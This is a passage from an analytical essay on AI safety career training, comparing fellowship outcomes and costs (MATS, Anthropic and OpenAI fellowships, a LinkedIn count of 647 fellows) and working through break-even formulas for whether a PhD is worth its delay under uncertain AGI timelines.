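In the same survey, 68% said they had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong, which takes far less time to write than a conference paper. Most thought their publication might not have appeared without MATS. But one respondent found that preparing a proposal and a five-minute talk had taken time from research, and another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

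In 2024, MATS followed 36 fellows who had taken an extension and found that 75% had published their results in some form. Within five months of the programme, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. Mentors and MATS had selected these fellows twice, so their outcomes are weak evidence about the average applicant.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports the later survey of 123 alumni, which asked how MATS had helped them. They mentioned better skills most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The programme therefore seems to introduce people to employers as much as it trains them. That is useful in a field where employers trust recommendations from people they know, but some of the benefit to a fellow may come at the expense of another applicant for the same job.

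### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic now runs a fellowship that is also a route into the company. Fellows spend four months on an empirical safety project and aim to publish the result. Anthropic pays them $3,850 a week and gives them about $15,000 a month for computing power, which is more than an AI Fellow received for a year's research costs. They mostly use public models and tools instead of the company's internal ones. In earlier cohorts, over 80% of fellows produced papers and over 40% received full-time job offers.

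According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 need strong Python programming but no PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. The offer rate is high for a four-month programme, but Anthropic does not break it down by team, and the programme has expanded beyond safety. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists five workstreams, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning. An offer to a fellow in either could be for work that makes AI more capable.

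The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) calls a pilot, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows study safety questions such as how to oversee AI agents or prevent severe misuse. They receive a stipend, computing support and a mentor, and must produce a substantial paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI prioritises research ability over credentials. Unlike the fellows in its 2018 programme, who worked in OpenAI's research teams, the current fellows have no access to its internal systems. The first class has not finished, so there are no placement figures.

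### Clay's count of 647 fellows

Programmes usually report on their own alumni, and each decides what to count. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 people. Its *Alumni outcomes* gives testimonials and successful examples but no placement rate. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay tried to compare nine programmes on the same basis.

Clay chose nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. MATS, Apart and PIBBS are mainly technical; GovAI, IAPS and Talos deal with policy; Tarbell trains journalists; and ERA and Pivotal cover several areas. He checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows and recorded any other fellowships they had done. The table gives his results. Its rows add up to 665 because some people attended more than one of the nine.

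| Programme | People | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought it inefficient that 72 people, or 11.1%, had gone on to another fellowship after one that should have prepared them for a job. A reader disagreed, since some people may need six months of funding and mentoring where others need three. Even two or three fellowships in a row take much less time than a PhD. The drawback for the field is that a person on their third fellowship takes a place from someone who has not had one.

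Only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand. Clay concluded that most programmes recruit people from outside the usual sequence of courses and fellowships.

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points, so it is probably not due to chance. The figures for IAPS and Tarbell come from too few people to be reliable. ERA may serve as an earlier step for many people, and Clay counted 13 links between it and GovAI. MATS had 13 links with SPAR, a part-time research programme, and nine with AI Safety Camp.

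The dataset covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. They may leave out less prestigious programmes, which would make the share with earlier experience too low. The share who did another fellowship later is also too low, because the data include people who were still on their first.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni worked in AI safety. He produced the figure quickly, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of safety work. Several readers were surprised by how high it was. In reply to one, he estimated that 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He did not try to estimate how many would have entered the field without a fellowship, and asked for help with that question.

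### Cost and time per person placed

Short programmes cost much less per person than PhD fellowships. The table uses the best available figure for each, but the published figures measure different things. The MATS figure covers only the stipend and maximum computing budget that MATS published for winter 2027. MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel, offices and staff, so its full cost is higher. The Anthropic figure leaves out the time of the company's researchers.

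| Programme | Cost per participant | Result counted | Cost per result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fellowship, 2018 and 2019 | $238,000 | 4 of 15 at least partly in safety | $890,000 | 3.4 years on average from award to end of PhD |
| AI Safety Camp | $600–3,000 | 5–10% became researchers because of the camp | $6,000–60,000 | weeks to months |
| MATS | $43,000–67,000 | 75% in the field | $58,000–90,000 | 12 weeks |
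| Anthropic Fellows | about $125,000 | over 40% offered a job there | under $313,000 | 4 months |

On these numbers, a funder could get ten or more people into safety work through MATS for the price of one from the first two classes of AI Fellows. Much of this gap arises because MATS selects people who want to work on safety and gives them a safety project, while the early AI Fellows could study what they liked. If all 15 early fellows had gone into safety, the cost would have been $238,000 each. The later classes, which had many more alignment researchers, would probably compare better.

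The AI Fellowship also bought more research time per dollar. A fellow received $50,000 a year plus tuition, which came to about $8,000 a month even with tuition at $47,000. MATS spends $14,000 to $22,000 a month on each fellow before housing. It is cheaper per person only because it is short, and much of the monthly difference comes from spending on computing power, which has become more important since 2018.

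A bigger problem is that only the camp's result estimates what the programme caused. MATS fellows had to show an interest in safety to get in, and many would have entered the field without the programme. According to MATS, half of its summer 2023 fellows said they might otherwise have done independent research that summer, and 46% said they might have studied on their own. If MATS redirected only 7.9% of its fellows, the rate Arb Research found for the camp, each new researcher would cost $550,000 to $850,000. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate, and MATS may also make people better researchers or get them into the field sooner. But the assumption about how many fellows MATS redirected changes the cost per researcher by a factor of almost ten, about as large as the gap between MATS and the early AI Fellowship.

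The lengths in the table leave out what people did before and after the programme. One reader of the camp's evaluation had left a job, spent four months learning and working on a camp project, and then attended MATS and its extension. They had since done about a year of independent research and had funding for another eight and a half months. That adds up to around two years of training and research on short-term funding, which is shorter than a PhD but much longer than 12 weeks.

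### PhDs among the fellows and their mentors

A substantial minority of people in short programmes have a PhD or are working towards one. In summer 2023, 13% of the 60 MATS fellows had a PhD and another 10% were working towards one. Of the following winter's fellows, 10% had a PhD and 48% were students of some kind, but MATS did not say how many of the students were doing PhDs. In the survey of the first four programmes, 20% of those who replied had a PhD and another 40% had a master's.

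MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that between 20 and 28% of applicants to the sixth to ninth cohorts gave a doctorate as their level of education. The figure for the tenth cohort is 8%, but that cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, against nearly 100% for the others, so the apparent fall may be due to missing answers. Some other programmes aim at people with more academic training. PIBBS looks for researchers who have a PhD or are close to one, and ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes PhD students from Harvard and Cambridge.

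For these people, a short programme adds to a PhD instead of replacing it. It can also fill the gap Gleave saw in PhD training by teaching students to judge whether a project would make AI safer. One MATS fellow returned to Imperial College London and tried to turn an idea from the programme into a PhD project. Others use the programme to leave their PhDs. Another respondent was about to join Anthropic and put their PhD on hold "for the foreseeable future".

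Mentors depend more on long training than participants do. Anthropic's list of potential mentors includes Jan Leike, who took the full academic route, and Collin Burns and Ethan Perez, whom the AI Fellowship supported as students. A programme can turn an engineer into a safety researcher in four months partly because its mentors have spent years learning which projects are worth doing.

Not all mentors took that route. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists 18 possible mentors from OpenAI. According to their biographies, four have completed a PhD, a fifth is on leave from one, and two have a master's as their highest degree. The other 11 biographies don't give enough information to determine the mentor's highest degree. Several mentors worked as software engineers before moving into safety.

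The supply of good mentors has limited short programmes from the start. The organisers of the first AI Safety Camp struggled to get replies from senior researchers. MATS alumni said the least helpful mentors were usually those with little time or little experience of mentoring. MATS has since grown from 15 mentors for 60 fellows in summer 2023 to about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026.

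Fellows still get far less mentoring than PhD students. An hour a week for 12 weeks gives a fellow 12 meetings, and a year's extension might add another 50, while Gleave counted about 250 over a five-year PhD. Some people have become mentors after much less formal training than a PhD. Fabien Roger, one of the eight people whom Arb Research thought AI Safety Camp had plausibly redirected, is now on Anthropic's list of mentors. Marius Hobbhahn attended MATS and later mentored there, but he was already a PhD student before he founded Apollo Research.

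## How to value a slow path when the deadline is uncertain

Even if transformative AI is close, twelve weeks of training takes up little of the time left, but five years could take up most of it. How much a delay matters depends on the survival chance, the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by a given date. The break-even multiplier is how many times more valuable training must make a person's later work to offset the delay. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023) works through an example. It is by Alex Lawsen, the adviser to whom 80,000 Hours referred readers for more on timelines.

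### Lawsen's example

Lawsen used a Metaculus forecast for AGI with a median of July 2027. It gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years after the time of writing, and a 9% chance that some system had already met the question's definition. Someone planning a career can set that 9% aside, so the chance that AGI would still not have arrived after six years was 41/91, or 45%.

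If work done after AGI is worth nothing, a career that starts six years late has 45% of the value of one that starts at once. To break even, the delay must make the later work about 2.2 times as valuable (91/41). Lawsen thought it very unlikely that work after AGI would be worthless, and warned readers not to take the forecast at face value.

A delay reduces the number of working years, but someone who reaches 2029 without AGI may still have many left. The example leaves this out because it treats a person as either having time for a career or not. Lawsen also quoted the forecast's 25% chance of AGI before August 2024 and 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050. Assuming a steady yearly chance of arrival between these dates, and ignoring everything after 2050, a person who started at once could expect about 9.4 working years before AGI. A person who started in 2029 could expect 5.3,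 or 56% as many, which lowers the break-even multiplier to 1.8.

### The break-even formula

A median is enough for a rough answer if the chance of arrival is the same every year. Call the median wait M and the delay d, both in years. The survival chance S halves every M years:

S = 2^(−d/M)

With a constant yearly chance, someone who finishes training before AGI arrives can expect as many working years as they could at the start. The delay therefore leaves them with exactly the share S of their original expected working years, and the break-even multiplier is

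1/S = 2^(d/M).

| Median wait | Yearly chance of arrival | Multiplier for a 5-year delay | Multiplier for a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 12 years | 5.6% | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 4 years | 15.9% | 2.38 | 5.66 |

In 2014, Ord assumed a timeline of about thirty years. His median in 2026 is twelve years, and the Metaculus median for AGI at the end of that year is four.

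When the wait is long, its exact length hardly matters. Moving the median from 25 years to 20 raises the multiplier for a five-year delay only from 1.15 to 1.19, while moving it from five years to four raises the multiplier from 2.00 to 2.38. In a comment on Lawsen's post, Benjamin Todd agreed that a change from 25 years to 20 would not affect the decision much, but thought that the chance of having less than ten years could matter a great deal.

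The multiplier compares a PhD graduate with the same person after five years in a job, not with the person who applied. Suppose a PhD would make someone three times as productive as they are now, and five years as an engineer would make them twice as productive. The PhD's multiplier is then 1.5, which is enough if the median wait is 12 years but not if it is four.

The formula assumes that a year of work is equally valuable whenever it happens, that the benefit of training lasts, and that nobody retires. Retirement matters only when the deadline is likely to be far off. If the median time to the deadline is 30 years and careers end 40 years from now, a five-year delay needs a multiplier of 1.22 instead of 1.12. If the median is four years, accounting for retirement changes the multiplier too little to show in the table.

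A constant yearly chance is also a simplification, since most people are unsure what that chance is. Suppose someone thinks the median wait is equally likely to be four years or 30. Their overall median is about nine years, for which the formula gives a multiplier of about 1.45. But most of their expected working years are in the slow case, and averaging over both cases gives only 1.20, or 1.34 if careers end after 40 years. Wide uncertainty therefore makes training look better than it does from the median alone, as long as a year of work is worth as much in a slow world as in a fast one, which Todd doubted.

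### Credit for work done during training

Lawsen thought it "badly wrong" to count a PhD as a pure delay. He compared it to an entry-level research job, though the first year or two of an American PhD often look more like school. His examples of useful student work were Alex Turner's thesis and Collin Burns's paper on finding knowledge inside language models.

Suppose a student's work is worth a fraction f of what they would otherwise have done in those years. Someone who starts a job at once does a share 1 − S of their expected work during the training period and the remaining share S afterwards. The student does f(1 − S) during training and mS afterwards, where m is the multiplier. The two paths are equally good when

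f(1 − S) + mS = 1, so m = f + (1 − f)/S.

*How should my timelines influence my career choice?* provides a real case. A master's student in Amsterdam put the chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years at about 50%. The student was choosing between a PhD of four to five years and becoming an engineer, which seemed to need much less preparation. With M = 15 and d = 5, the survival chance is 2^(−1/3), or 0.79. If the PhD work counted for nothing, the multiplier would be 1/0.79 = 1.26. If it were worth half as much as the engineering, the multiplier would be

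0.5 + 0.5/0.79 = 1.13.

A PhD would be worth the time if it made this student's later work 13% more valuable. The student enjoyed research more than pure engineering and doubted they could code as well as the strongest applicants, and either factor could easily make a bigger difference than 13%. If the median deadline were four years away, the PhD would have to make their later work 69% more valuable, so the student would need a much stronger reason to do it.

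An f of one half is only an illustration. A PhD on an unrelated subject has an f close to zero. A student who does as much for alignment as they would in a junior job has an f of one, and then any lasting improvement makes the degree worthwhile.

Lawsen added that some careers require a PhD. Someone who skips it enters a different career, rather than the same one six years earlier, and may also spend the first couple of years there learning the basics. The choice between the two careers will often depend on things unrelated to timelines.

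### The premium on early work

In a comment on the post, Todd challenged the assumption that a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens. He thought the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10 to 20% when the danger arrived. Work on building the community would then be worth 10 to 20% more for each year it came earlier. Todd estimated that a year of work now was worth three to ten times as much as one in ten years. He also thought, as Ord had argued in 2014, that some research steps had to be done in sequence, so 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten years.

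A yearly premium g on early work multiplies the loss from a delay of d years by (1 + g)^d. With a premium of 15%, the multiplier is 2.01 for a five-year delay and 4.05 for a ten-year delay.

| Median wait | 5 years, no premium | 5 years, 15% premium | The same, with f = 0.5 | 10 years, 15% premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.12 | 2.26 | 1.63 | 5.10 |
| 12 years | 1.33 | 2.68 | 1.84 | 7.21 |
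| 4 years | 2.38 | 4.78 | 2.89 | 22.9 |

A 15% premium reduces the value of a student's slow path as much as a deadline with a median of about five years. For a student with a 30-year median, the premium accounts for nearly all the value lost to delay. So for anyone who expects a long wait, whether the premium is real matters more than the exact timeline.

The field has certainly grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that full-time technical staff doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, with a fitted growth rate of 21% a year since 2010. That rate is probably too low, because the analysis assumes every organisation has always been its current size, which inflates the early numbers. Including policy and other non-technical staff, the total rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year, which matches Todd's figure. But the later count covered more organisations,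 which may explain part of the rise.

Growth in the number of researchers does not necessarily make early research more valuable. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty as depending on the total work done before the deadline. In that model, if AI arrives in 2035, a result from 2032 adds as much as an equally relevant one from 2027. Todd's premium applies most clearly to recruiting and teaching, which bring in more workers, and to research that other researchers must build on. The premium is probably too high for a student whose alternative is an ordinary engineering job.

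Lawsen agreed that a fuller model should include growth, but replied that he had also left out considerations on the other side. One is that a PhD mostly replaces a person's least experienced years rather than delaying their whole career. Another is that growth may even make research leads more valuable, if most newcomers are junior and need direction. This second point is strong for PhDs because their main purpose is to produce research leads, but it doesn't apply to graduates who remain contributors.

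Lawsen also expected people working just before AGI to understand it much better. Todd accepted that this could make later work more valuable. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* rejects the stronger claim that researchers working shortly before AGI will obviously be better placed, and that resources should therefore shift away from current work.

His last reply concerned changes of mind. It is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, so a student whose timelines shorten can leave. But Lawsen saw that if the arrival of AGI is what changes the student's mind, it is too late to switch. A student who learns that there is more time always has time to act on the news, which is a reason to plan for a shorter wait. The option to leave has no value in the break-even formula, because the formula assumes that AGI arrives without warning. The forecasts of the early 2020s did give a warning, which a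 student could have acted on.

### The case for acting as if time is shorter

Todd also argued that each person may achieve more if AGI comes soon. Someone who gives equal chances to short, medium and long timelines might then want the community to put 70% of its effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others. Some people would still train for the long term, but fewer than if effort were divided by probability alone.

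Cotton-Barratt had modelled this effect eight years earlier. He compared work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years with work for one where it arrives in the 50 years after that. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so one more person's contribution counts for more. He multiplied three ratios and used the median guesses of a few colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early AI 0.22 times as likely as late AI. They thought present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work:

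0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

In the first model, direct work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as work on the late one, although early AI was much less likely. A second model assumed that work done now attracts more work later, so its effect keeps growing. In that model, work on the late problem was about 50% more valuable. Paying for doctorates fits mainly the second model, because it is meant to enlarge the future workforce. However, the guesses varied widely, and those for the amount of future work ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, enough to reverse the first model's result.

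*Timelines to what?* applies the same idea to a master's degree in public policy. Suppose the degree lasts from January 2027 to December 2028 and makes the graduate 40% more effective in each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two choices are equally valuable, because starting work at once gives seven years of work, and studying first gives five years worth 1.4 times as much each, which is also seven.

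The essay then replaces the single date with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. On these figures the degree is the better choice, because the student misses 15% and gains 0.4 × 45%, or 18%, from the years 2029 to 2036. Next, the essay triples the weight of work before 2029 and cuts the weight of work after 2036 to a third. The period before 2029 then carries 44% of the total, and the degree is clearly the worse choice.

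The extra weight decides the result, and a weight well below three would be enough. The student loses 15 points times the weight and gains 18, so the two choices tie at a weight of 1.2. The essay says its weights may be totally wrong, since they are adapted from answers to a different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving. Its author is on leave from a master's and probably won't return.

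The same figures apply to a six-year PhD that starts in January 2027. By the end of 2032, 40% of the importance has passed without the extra weights and 68% with them. If student work counts for nothing, the PhD needs a multiplier of 1.7 without the weights and 3.1 with them. If student work is worth half as much as a job, the multipliers fall to 1.3 and 2.1.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) offers a good reply to the argument about leverage. It points out that longer timelines give people more time to build up resources and understanding. It also estimates that, if humans keep control, the future would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than by 2027. The main reason is that a sudden early takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Preventing an AI takeover is therefore worth more in the later case,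 and concentrating on 2027 makes sense only if someone could reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more there. The paper warns that its answer could easily have been different on another day.

They still thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines. Most prospective PhD students are not in that position. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* says that newcomers often drop everything for urgent projects without the skills to add much to them. It suggests that they write down their probabilities for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make a plan for each date, estimate each plan's impact, and follow the one with the highest probability-weighted impact. This helps people notice when they have a good plan only for 2042. But the method scores each plan in only one scenario, and a PhD finished in 2032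 would still be useful if AGI came in 2042. Adding up each plan's value across all three dates would be better. One reader thought people overestimated how long they needed to train, since a few newcomers had contributed within a year, though most of these had a background in machine learning or AI.

### Ord's case for slow projects

Toby Ord is less willing to give up slow projects. His 2026 essay for Forethought loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, but he gives an 80% chance that it will come between three and 100 years from now. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it will come within five years.

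A five-year project therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, so its break-even multiplier is 1.25. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought there was no time for another, but he now thinks that argument is weaker than he believed.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. With a 12-year median timeline, an option that takes ten years to pay off has to be only 1.78 times as valuable as an immediate one to make up for the chance of being late, so that chance would seldom reverse a large advantage. Ord doesn't guess higher than half partly because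 safety work is likely to be more neglected now than later, which he thinks sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Toby Ord includes completing a PhD in his list of slow projects, along with founding a research field and training students. But his most impressive examples involve many people. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. A PhD directly improves one person's work. It resembles those examples only if the graduate later trains others or opens up a new area of research. Ord's examples are also all projects that succeeded.

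The essay's argument also applies to what a student should study. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the main techniques and the people in government may all have changed, so Ord is less enthusiastic about work tailored to the present situation. A student who expects to graduate in 2032 has the same reason to prefer methods that would still be useful if developers changed how they build AI.

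Even forecasters known for short timelines are very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has forecast when AI will be as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast had a median of 2030 but left a 37% chance that such AI would arrive after January 2033. Someone who finished a PhD in January 2033 would need a multiplier of about 2.7 with no credit for student work, or 1.9 with half credit.

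Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI. He worries that people already working on AI risks may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it, but he isn't sure, because nobody knows everything those people are working on.

### One person's choice and a funder's portfolio

Tristan Cook, one of the first to reply to Lawsen's post, agreed that people should avoid point estimates and pay attention to personal fit. But he thought the community should also ask how many of its members ought to do PhDs. Since most forecasts had moved the deadline closer, he thought the best number was probably lower than before, which would mean "raising the 'personal fit bar'" for the degree. Lawsen replied that first deciding what fraction of a community should do each kind of work is usually a bad way to allocate talent.

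The break-even multiplier can serve as Cook's bar without any central plan. If the median wait falls from 12 years to four, the bar for a five-year PhD rises from 1.33 to 2.38, or from 1.17 to 1.69 if student work counts for half. Only people whose multipliers lie between the old bar and the new one should change their minds. If fit varies so much that a PhD makes some people ten times as valuable and others less valuable, few people will be in that range and Lawsen's title is about right. If most good candidates would become one to three times as valuable, many of them will be in it and Cook is right. Nobody has measured these gains, and the guesses about what a PhD teaches are compatible with either view.

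A funder faces a different problem, because it can support hundreds of people. If it put everyone on the path with the highest expected value, it would run into diminishing returns there and have nobody ready for the other scenarios. Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late AI. Ord makes the same recommendation to funders, career advisers and movement builders. A student can still specialise in a late scenario if other people are covering the early ones.

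Forethought's note also advises funders differently from researchers. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, there will be little time to set up projects or train people, so money will be hard to use well. The note therefore advises funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035, which would leave time for someone who starts a PhD in 2027 to finish. So a funder could reasonably pay for doctorates while advising its most experienced grantees to work on urgent problems.

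How quickly funders should spend is less clear. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, at a time when they were spending at most 3%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% even with an aggressive timeline, but says the model is certainly wrong. A funder who accepted the higher rates could spend more each year on both slow and fast programmes, but would still have to decide how to divide the money.

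### Which deadline counts

The formula requires a date, but forecasters are predicting different events. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score such predictions, compared three forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 but does not define it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a strict definition and has a median of 2050, while the AI Futures Project forecasts automated coding. For a five-year PhD, the break-even multiplier is 1.16 if the median is 2050 and 2⁵, or 32, if it is one year away.

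Researchers need to have solved alignment by the time transformative AI, in Ord's sense, arrives. But a human researcher's work could lose most of its value sooner, once AI does most alignment research. Lifland and colleagues forecast a similar milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher that could replace a company's human AI researchers. They defined it for AI research in general, and automated alignment research could come later, especially if its results are harder to check.

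In spring 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in the group, gave a 50% chance that a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive before 2029. By November the whole group had moved to 2027. If forecasts keep moving at this rate, an applicant's calculation could be out of date before the course begins.

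Once AI can do alignment work, people will probably still choose goals, check results and decide which findings to trust. Suppose the median wait for automation is one year. If human work then became worthless, the break-even multiplier for a five-year PhD would be 32, which is more than training could plausibly achieve. If human work instead kept a quarter of its value until transformative AI, with a median wait of three more years, the multiplier would fall to 4.7, or to 2.8 if student work counts at half value. This is still a high bar, and it depends heavily on how much of its value human work keeps.

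Greenblatt's estimates in *Timelines to what?* give another reason not to treat automation as the deadline. His views on capabilities imply about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, but he estimated that 60% of the importance of decisions about AI falls after 2032. Someone who graduates in 2032 might arrive in time for many of these decisions. They would need to be useful for something other than running experiments, which favours training in judgement over technique.

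### The classes of 2018 and 2022

The AI Fellowship's first and last classes can be judged by forecasts from around the time Open Philanthropy chose them. The table assumes that a fellow had five years of training left. The Metaculus row uses the January 2023 forecast that Lawsen quoted, made several months after the last class won its awards.

| Class | Forecast | Median wait | Multiplier | Multiplier with f = 0.5 |
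|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | expert survey used by Ord: 2040 | 22 years | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| 2018 | most-cited researchers in that survey: 2050 | 32 years | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 2022 | AI researchers surveyed in 2022: 2060 | 38 years | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 2022 | Metaculus question quoted by Lawsen | 5.2 years | 1.95 | 1.47 |

In 2016, Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. A chance of exactly 10% implies a multiplier of only 1.03. The expected delay was therefore a weak objection to a five-year PhD on any of the 2018 forecasts. Giving up an early start could have mattered much more. Todd's premium of 15% raises the multiplier in the first row from 1.17 to 2.35, or to 1.68 with half credit.

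Half credit is too generous for most of the first class, because they were studying other subjects. The multiplier applies to later alignment work, so a graduate who never did any could not make up for the delay, however long the timeline. Alignment research was much more common in the class of 2022, so more of those fellows' student work should count.

For the class of 2022, the value of a PhD depended on which forecast a student believed. Researchers in the newer survey gave a later date than those in the older one, while the Metaculus question implied that a PhD had to make later work 1.95 times as valuable to be worthwhile. Lawsen thought AGI as the question defined it was too weak to make later work worthless, so that figure is probably too high.

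These figures apply to a student who is deciding whether to start. Most fellows had already started when they won, and their awards did not cause the delay. A typical member of the 2018 class probably had about three and a half years of support ahead, for which the 2040 forecast gives a multiplier of 1.12.

Three members of the class of 2022 had not begun their PhDs when they won their fellowships. If their PhDs take the usual five years, they will have about nine months left in December 2026. Only those months count in deciding whether to finish, because the earlier years are already spent. Finishing is worthwhile if it multiplies the value of their later work by at least 1.14 when the median wait until the deadline is four years, or by at least 1.68 when it is one year. These thresholds don't count the value of the research they do in the remaining months.
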